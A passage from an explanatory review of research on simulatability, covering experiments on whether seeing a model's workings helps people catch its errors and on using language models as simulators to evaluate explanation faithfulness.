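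But people who could simulate the model well did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates differed from the model's predictions by about as much with the visible two-input model as with the hidden eight-input one. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation between the two, so it could have missed a smaller one. Following the model more closely would have helped, since people's own estimates were less accurate on average than its predictions.

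The most surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it priced the same apartment with one bathroom. People without a model gave lower prices than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the coefficients corrected its price less than people who did not. The difference was small, about $37,000 or 2.5% of the model's price, according to the reported statistics.

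Good simulation can't fully explain this failure. People who saw two coefficients were the best at simulating the model and people who saw eight were the worst, but the number of inputs made no significant difference to how much people corrected the price. The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by more than $450,000. People corrected that price by similar amounts whether or not they saw the coefficients.

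### Guessing first and getting a warning

To test whether New York's high prices had confused people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the prices divided by ten. The results were much the same. For the three-bathroom apartment, the difference in correction was about $6,700 on a price of about $150,000, proportionally larger than before. They then changed the procedure in two further experiments.

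| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom apartment's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | None | Less correction |
| Second | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| Third | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| Fourth | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

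The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $700,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the model, which gives a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

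In this experiment, seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Making an estimate before they saw any coefficients may have led them to look at the apartment properly. But the researchers also shortened the practice and dropped the question about what the model would predict, so the order of the steps may not be the only cause.

The fourth experiment tested attention more directly. It used only the two-input model and included a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. People who saw the message corrected the model more whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the coefficients no longer made a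 significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload, since people looking at coefficients may not notice that an apartment is strange. The researchers also suspected that people who had just simulated the model's high price used it as a starting point for their own estimate. People who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they underestimated its prediction and started from a better number. However, the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, where no one was asked to simulate the model, and overload alone could explain that result.

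The warning's effect was clearer for the larger apartment than for the smaller one. Without the warning, the gap between people with and without coefficients was about 3.5 standard errors for each apartment. With it, the gap was zero for the larger apartment and 1.6 standard errors for the smaller one. If the standard errors were similar in both halves of the experiment, the warning almost certainly narrowed the gap for the larger apartment, but the change for the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

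### A bad proxy or a lack of attention

One reading of these experiments is that simulatability fails as a proxy. The people who simulated the model best were no better at relying on it wisely or catching its mistakes. A developer who chose the visible two-input model because it was easy to simulate would not have improved either outcome.

The other explanation is that people understood the model but were not paying attention to the apartment. The best evidence for this is that the researchers looked at the coefficients, saw that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for any extra bathroom, and designed apartments to exploit this. Doctors found the faults in the pneumonia model in a similar way. Both groups were studying a model to find its weaknesses, while the participants were trying to get through twelve apartments.

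In a pilot study, people priced a new apartment before seeing the model's prediction, and those who had seen its two coefficients gave prices closer to that prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot add to the model's price. This shows some understanding, but it may not help people catch the model's mistakes, because someone who has adopted the model's rule will find its price for three bathrooms reasonable.

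The attention reading explains why seeing the coefficients did harm, but not easily why it didn't help once people were paying attention. A warned participant who knew that the model had added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms could have subtracted most of it, and so should have done better than a warned participant who knew nothing about how the model worked. On the larger apartment, the two groups did almost equally well. Perhaps the warning was all people needed, or perhaps they could add up the coefficients without seeing what those implied for an unusual apartment. The second explanation is plausible because Slack and colleagues found that people were better at running small networks than at answering "what if" questions about them.

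Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a more general reason why simulation and error detection might come apart. They distinguish between knowing what the model will say, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. If *g*(*x*) is the model's output for a case *x* and *f*(*x*) is the right answer, the model is wrong whenever

*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

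Simulating a model gives people its output, *g*(*x*), but when a model is advising them, they can usually see that output already. They lack the correct answer, *f*(*x*). Chen and colleagues prove, within their formal framework, that explanations drawn only from the model can't improve people's ability to recognise its errors unless those people have some knowledge of the task. This is a reason to treat simulatability as a proxy for how well people know a model's behaviour, but not for how well they detect its errors.

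A lack of relevant knowledge does not fully explain the apartment results, though. People without a model gave the three-bathroom apartment a lower price, so participants probably had some of that knowledge. The people who saw coefficients either did not use it or could not connect it to what they knew about the model.

The experiments also compared groups, and the published results do not show whether the individuals who simulated the model best were better or worse at correcting it. The participants were members of the public doing one task with one linear model. They received a flat fee, so careless estimates did not reduce their pay, and professionals with more at stake might be more careful.

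Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to make them benefit from seeing how a model works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) paid 280 people a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions of bicycle rentals. Some of them saw the six curves of the generalized additive model (GAM) they could use. The curves had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model or on how accurate their predictions were. But Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether anyone could simulate the model, so people may have ignored the curves.

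### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Prediction tests may miss differences that matter in practice because they make people pay attention. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction test with a real decision, using the same 24 pictures of meals for both. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

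In the prediction test, 183 people tried to guess the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the other experiment, people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
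| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The similar meals helped people overrule the AI when it was wrong, but the prediction test did not reveal this. People's preferences did not reflect it either, since those making real decisions preferred the lists, even though the lists left them worse at correcting the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. Predicting an AI's decision from an explanation requires thinking about the explanation, but people making their own decisions can accept the AI's recommendation without doing so. Participants in the prediction test had found the lists more demanding, so people making real decisions may have skipped them. When 11 other people thought aloud while making decisions, their preferences resembled those from the prediction test. The researchers suggest that having to talk made them more attentive.

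This is good evidence that equal scores on a prediction test do not guarantee equal performance when people use the AI. It is weaker evidence against simulatability itself, because participants saw the true fat content of each meal and could have matched the AI about 75% of the time just by giving the right answer. They averaged only 64%, so this score may be a poor measure of how well they understood the AI. Balanced items like Hase and Bansal's might have distinguished between the two explanations.

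### Professionals and better-informed users

Recent studies of professionals mostly measure how explanations affect reliance on a model, without testing whether participants can predict the model's output. They still show whether expertise removes the problems that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found.

It seems to help in some settings. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Explanations written by a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases. However, both groups did worse on the AI's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. This fits the third apartment experiment, where people made their own estimates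 first.

The order of the steps also mattered in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). Eight professional sleep scorers marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with help from a neural network. The transparent version displayed the network's confidence and the signals that had influenced it most. When the scorers used the network to check work they had already done, the transparent version improved their performance by a median of about 30% over the opaque one, but it also took them longer. Eight people are too few to settle much. Nobody could have worked through this network by hand, so the result supports showing experts useful information more than it supports simulatability.

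Other experts have been easier to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. Citations give people a way to check advice without revealing how the model works, but many of these physicians seem to have taken them as a reason not to check. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations also failed to help them recognise a biased model.

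Knowing more about how a system works also doesn't always make people more careful with it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half of them watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group did better on questions about the system, but their letters contained more errors, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word.

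People can spot a spelling mistake without understanding a language model, so this result points to attention or trust more than to a lack of understanding. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. The longer video may also have tired people out, since it lasted more than twice as long as the shorter one. The result is fragile because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and a pilot study with eight people had found the opposite pattern.

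However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research from 2019 in which people who accurately understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses made better decisions with it, even though the AI was no more accurate. Chen and colleagues distinguish this knowledge of when a model is wrong from knowledge of what it will output. A simulatability test that used only ordinary cases would probably not measure whether people know when the model is wrong.

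### An experiment that could decide

Researchers would have to vary understanding and attention separately to choose between the two readings. They could recruit estate agents, who know what apartments are worth, and pay them for accuracy. Half would practise with the coefficients until they could predict the model's price for new apartments, including unusual ones. The other half would spend the same time pricing apartments using the model's predictions without seeing its coefficients.

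Half of each group would also be reminded to look for anything unusual before giving a price. The reminder would appear with every apartment and not mention bathrooms, so it would direct people's attention without giving away the mistake. The agents would price both ordinary apartments and ones that the model gets badly wrong for different reasons. Afterwards, they would be tested on whether they still understood the model by saying what it would have predicted if one feature had been different.

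If people understand the model and miss its mistakes only because they aren't paying attention, the trained agents should catch more mistakes than the untrained ones when both groups get the reminder. If the trained agents do no better, despite still predicting the model's prices accurately, simulatability is a poor proxy for this use. Researchers would also have to count unnecessary corrections to predictions for ordinary apartments, because someone who distrusts every prediction will catch all the mistakes.

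In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) already combined most of these measurements. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final one. Afterwards they answered questions that tested their understanding of the model. In the study, 782 people predicted reoffending and 561 predicted the main tree species in a forest, and the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Repeating the apartment experiment with both estate agents and members of the public would show whether being able to simulate a model helps only people who already know the task.

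The experiment would need roughly 450 trained and 450 untrained agents, all given the reminder, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the first apartment experiment. There, seeing the coefficients changed people's corrections to the three-bathroom apartment's price by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

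## Whether a language model can replace the person in the test

Recruiting 900 estate agents would be expensive, and even small tests on people are slow. Many researchers therefore ask a language model, instead of a person, to predict the output of the model they are studying. They call this automated simulatability, and the language model that makes the predictions is the simulator.

Using a language model instead of a person can save years of work. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions, one with an explanation and one without. At half a minute per prediction, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than three years to make them all.

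Replacing the person with a language model changes what the test measures. Lipton's definition of simulatability depends on the limits of human cognition. A language model can read thousands of words without tiring, and it may have learned the task from the same texts as the model it is predicting. If its predictions improve when it reads an explanation, the explanation contained information useful to it, but a person might have missed that information or already known it.

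In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard and use language models only to approximate it. Mayne and colleagues want to know how much an explanation helps any observer predict a model, so their simulators don't have to resemble people. Their results provide little evidence about human understanding unless somebody also tests people.

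### What an explanation implies

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. This explanation was sensible but misleading, because anyone who read it would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, and it answered the opposite.

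To look for such cases on a large scale, the researchers had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. On a dataset of factual yes-or-no questions, the explanation implied an answer to only 53–59% of them. The researchers set the others aside and calculated

precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer

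If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 83%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the six questions differ more from one another.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. Reasoning the model wrote before answering was not much better than a justification it wrote afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how many answers people would have predicted correctly without the explanations.

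Three people judged each question, so a single explanation could require 30 judgements. The researchers therefore checked whether language models could make these judgements instead. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Factual questions | Which of two replies people prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
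| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a low standard on the second task, where people disagreed so much that it is unclear which judgement GPT-4 should have matched. The researchers had also narrowed the job to working out what a text implies, so that people's answers would be more consistent. A language model could work this out well without predicting another model the way a person would.

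### When the simulator already knows the answer

*ConSim* (2025), by Antonin Poché and colleagues, used language models to compare ways of producing concept-based explanations, which describe patterns in a classifier's internal activity in recognisable words. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 follow-up by Poché and others, the language model acting as simulator receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some conditions, explanations. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier is right on half of the texts. *ConSim* found that some explanation methods consistently ranked above others across datasets, classifiers and simulators.

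In the follow-up, Poché and colleagues repeated the comparison with new classifiers and four fairly small language models as simulators. They added two kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written rationales. The explanation methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but explanations hardly changed the scores. With three of the simulators, average scores were around 64–68%, and concept-based explanations generally added only one to three points. Written rationales did not reliably help any of the three. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations than without.

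Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts on their own instead of predicting the classifier's labels. The clearest evidence comes from one set of film reviews. Even without examples or explanations, every simulator gave the correct label for more than 90% of the reviews but matched the classifier on only about half. Instructing the simulators to copy the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores across the datasets.

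On several other datasets, simulators that knew only the names of the classes scored above 0.7. If the classifier is wrong about 50 of 100 texts, a simulator that labels every text correctly matches it 50 times. To reach 70 matches, a simulator must match at least 20 of the 50 errors. The simulators did this without seeing any of the classifier's predictions, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. For example, both might take a surgeon for a physician if the biography hardly mentions surgery. Balancing right and wrong predictions is therefore not enough when the simulator and the classifier make similar mistakes.

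The quality of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference. In one test, the simulator had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed only words that counted against the label, such as "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

The gains might also be small because the explanations contained little useful information, and Poché and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the simulators ignored them. But the gains were clearest for categories that were hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the idea that simulators use explanations mainly when they can't easily solve the task themselves. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. A more capable model might use explanations better,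 although it would probably also be better at the task itself.

### Why hiding the class names does not help

In some tests, ConSim replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that simulators could not answer from the text alone. A simulator then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. The examples are a poor guide, because the classifier is wrong about roughly half of them. But if an explanation links Class_0 with operating theatres, the simulator can work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself.

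To show how much this matters, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only named each class and contained no information about how the classifier works. When the class names were hidden, these explanations scored on average 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above having no explanation. When the names were visible, they made a difference of only 0.2 points. Deleting class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them.

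Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more texts that the classifier gets wrong.
- Include an explanation that only reveals the class names, and check that real methods beat it.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately and favour the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance.
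- Use new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they learned in training.

The last recommendation is probably the most important, because it removes the shortcut instead of trying to correct for it. Adding more errors can create a new shortcut. If there are only two classes and the classifier is wrong about 70% of texts, a simulator that can solve the task will score 70% by always giving the wrong answer.

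### How much of the gap an explanation closes

In a counterfactual test by Mayne and colleagues, eighteen language models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. A simulator received the question, the model's answer and a second question about a similar case. In most of the datasets, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in one or two details. The simulator predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over five simulators.

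They reported what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 94% to 96% also closes a third of the gap, although accuracy improves by only 2 percentage points instead of 10.

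Every model's explanations helped on average. The gain, meaning the share of prediction errors that the explanations eliminated, ranged from 11% for the smallest version of Qwen 3, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, to 37% for a small version of Gemma 3, where it rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Even an ideal simulator could not reach a gain of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. For one larger version of Qwen 3, the estimated ceiling was 78% and the measured gain was 36%.

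The averages combine datasets with very different results. Explanations closed 43% of the gap on questions about diabetes, but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations made predictions about moral dilemmas worse, with one version of Gemma 3 having a normalized gain of −30%.

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the share was lower for the more capable models than for the smallest ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Some of the explanations counted as highly misleading may not be at fault, since the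 count includes any predictions that all five simulators would have got wrong anyway.

### Whether a baseline removes the shortcut

Mayne and colleagues measure the gain, which protects their result from the simplest form of the shortcut. A simulator that solves the task itself and ignores the explanation should make the same prediction with or without it, so its gain will be about zero. The shortcut can therefore hide an explanation's usefulness, but it can't by itself produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues found.

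However, a simulator can read an explanation closely and still learn nothing specific to the model that wrote it. An explanation of a heart disease diagnosis might remind the simulator that chest pain during exercise is a warning sign. This would help it judge the second patient, but its prediction would then match that of any model with reasonable medical knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. If explanations helped only by revealing how their own author decides, the replacements should have been of little use. The table gives the normalized gains for the three best models in each family:

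| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Models' own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But explanations from other models provided 88–95% of the gain. Using a model's own explanations added only between about half a percentage point and a little over one point of accuracy.

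One question about whether an employee would leave shows where this advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered yes, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. All five simulators correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about a second employee, who had been there longer and was better educated, when they used GPT-5.2's own explanation, but predicted it incorrectly when they used Claude's.

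Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. When a simulator read Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning about one question, the share of its predictions that exactly matched Llama 3's answers to another question rose by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning raised exact matches for two other models by an average of 18 points. In one published example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions the office the second question is about. That would help anyone answer the question, whichever model they were trying to predict.

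Other models' explanations could still contain some accurate information about the model under study, because different models may decide in similar ways. The 88–95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the gain that comes from general help with the task. But only the small remainder is good evidence that models know something about their own decisions that an outside model does not.

The gain also depends on the simulator. The two strongest simulators improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 to 12. Normalizing reduces this difference but does not remove it. The two strongest closed about 23–24% of the gap and the others 33–36%. A developer could therefore make explanations look more helpful by choosing a weaker simulator.

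### Whether better predictions show faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues present their measure as a test of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Even if this is true, an explanation that helps the observer is not necessarily faithful.

Suppose the court's network relies mainly on a defendant's postcode, but its explanations mention only earlier convictions. If defendants from certain postcodes also tend to have more convictions, a lawyer who believes the explanations will predict most ratings correctly. The explanations would have a positive gain even though they describe the wrong cause. She would need to compare the ratings of two files with the same convictions but different postcodes to discover this.

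Mayne and colleagues chose real records because artificial changes can produce nonsense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict one another. They also wanted to change more than one detail at a time, since models may respond to combinations. But real records preserve the correlations that allow a false explanation to predict well. Some of their pairs differ in only one detail, which helps, but the overall score averages over all pairs. A test of faithfulness would probably also need artificial changes, at least where they produce a believable case.

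A faithful explanation can also fail to help predict a model's other answers. Chen and colleagues describe a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and answers that the hummingbird is heavier. Knowing that it made this comparison does not reveal whether it would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

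In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about testing whether self-explanations are faithful. They argue that a language model produces explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. They add that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and that asking for an explanation may affect the decision.

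Mayne and colleagues' results address some of these objections. Rewording the instructions to one model raised its normalized gain only from 26% to 30%, and random variation in the two models they checked was too small to account for most of the failed predictions. The advantage of models' own explanations is also some evidence against the claim that models have no access to how they decide. This advantage was smallest, but still present, in Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

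*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats an explanation's faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities, which seems right here. A positive gain is direct evidence that an explanation is useful to the simulator, but only weak evidence that it describes what determined the output.

### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth's earlier experiment with GPT-4's explanations tested both people and language models. The explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points. On a larger set of the same kinds of question, which also covered two other models' explanations, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and the more capable GPT-4.1's by about 15.

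These gains are not directly comparable, because the language models could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4 with the help of its step-by-step reasoning, its average accuracy across the seven kinds of question rose from 54% to 70%. But it also declined less often, 19% of the time instead of 36%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 79%, a gain of 7 points instead of 16.

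The direct comparison with people is more worrying. GPT-3.5's yes-or-no predictions matched people's on 60% of the questions without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 was the better simulator but agreed with people slightly less, on about 57% of questions in both conditions. These rates are only a little higher than the roughly 53% expected between two people who are each right 61% of the time, as Hong and Roth's participants were, and whose mistakes are unrelated.

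Hong and Roth did not report how often two people agreed, so some of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among people. They also had only about 50 comparisons for each kind of question. But their results give no reason to assume that a more accurate simulator is a better substitute for a person.

Explanations may also help people and language models on different kinds of questions. People improved most, by six points, on questions with extra background facts. GPT-4.1 improved by less than two points on these questions when it read GPT-4's explanations, because it already predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly without them. The six-point gain comes from only 100 questions and could be due to chance, but a researcher who tested only GPT-4.1 would have no reason to look into it.

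An explanation can improve a simulator's predictions partly by correcting the simulator's own biases, and that correction may not help people who don't share them. Hong and Roth's simulators tended to repeat the model's original answer, and explanations usually reduced this tendency. Mayne and colleagues' simulators had the opposite problem. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 12–20%.

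These results are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The difference in tasks may explain the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied and discarded questions it did not settle, while Hong and Roth's participants had to guess every answer. The two experiments also used different people and language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth say it is still unknown how closely language models' predictions match people's.

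### What would validate a stand-in

To show that a language model can stand in for people, researchers would need to give both the same items under the same rules. The rules should either require both to guess or allow both to decline. Several people should answer each item, because how much they agree with each other shows how closely a language model can be expected to match them.

A language model that replaces people in the test should match their overall accuracy, but it should also gain from the same explanations and be misled by the same ones. Suppose people gain eight points of accuracy from one kind of explanation and two from another, while the language model gains 20 and five. The language model could help a developer choose between the two kinds, but it would greatly exaggerate how much people learn from either.

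Baer and colleagues' jagged curves would make a good test because nobody could know the rule in advance. People did much worse with inaccurate heatmaps than with accurate ones. A simulator that scored 95% with accurate heatmaps and 90% with inaccurate ones would do the task much better than people, but it would be a poor way to find out which heatmaps help people.

Researchers should also include explanations that ought to fail. Chen and colleagues had a model justify the answer it had not chosen, which reduced precision from 83% to 38%. Poché and colleagues' explanations that reveal only the class names would be a useful addition. If an explanation improves a simulator's predictions but teaches people nothing about the model, the simulator has failed as a substitute for them.

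The simulator would then have to predict people's results for a kind of explanation the researchers had not used to select or adjust it. Otherwise, they would know only that it reproduces human results they already have, when they want to use it to avoid collecting new ones.

Even a simulator that passed a comparison with people might not remain valid. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to increase the normalized gain. A model trained this way might learn to write explanations that help language models more than they help people, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison after training.
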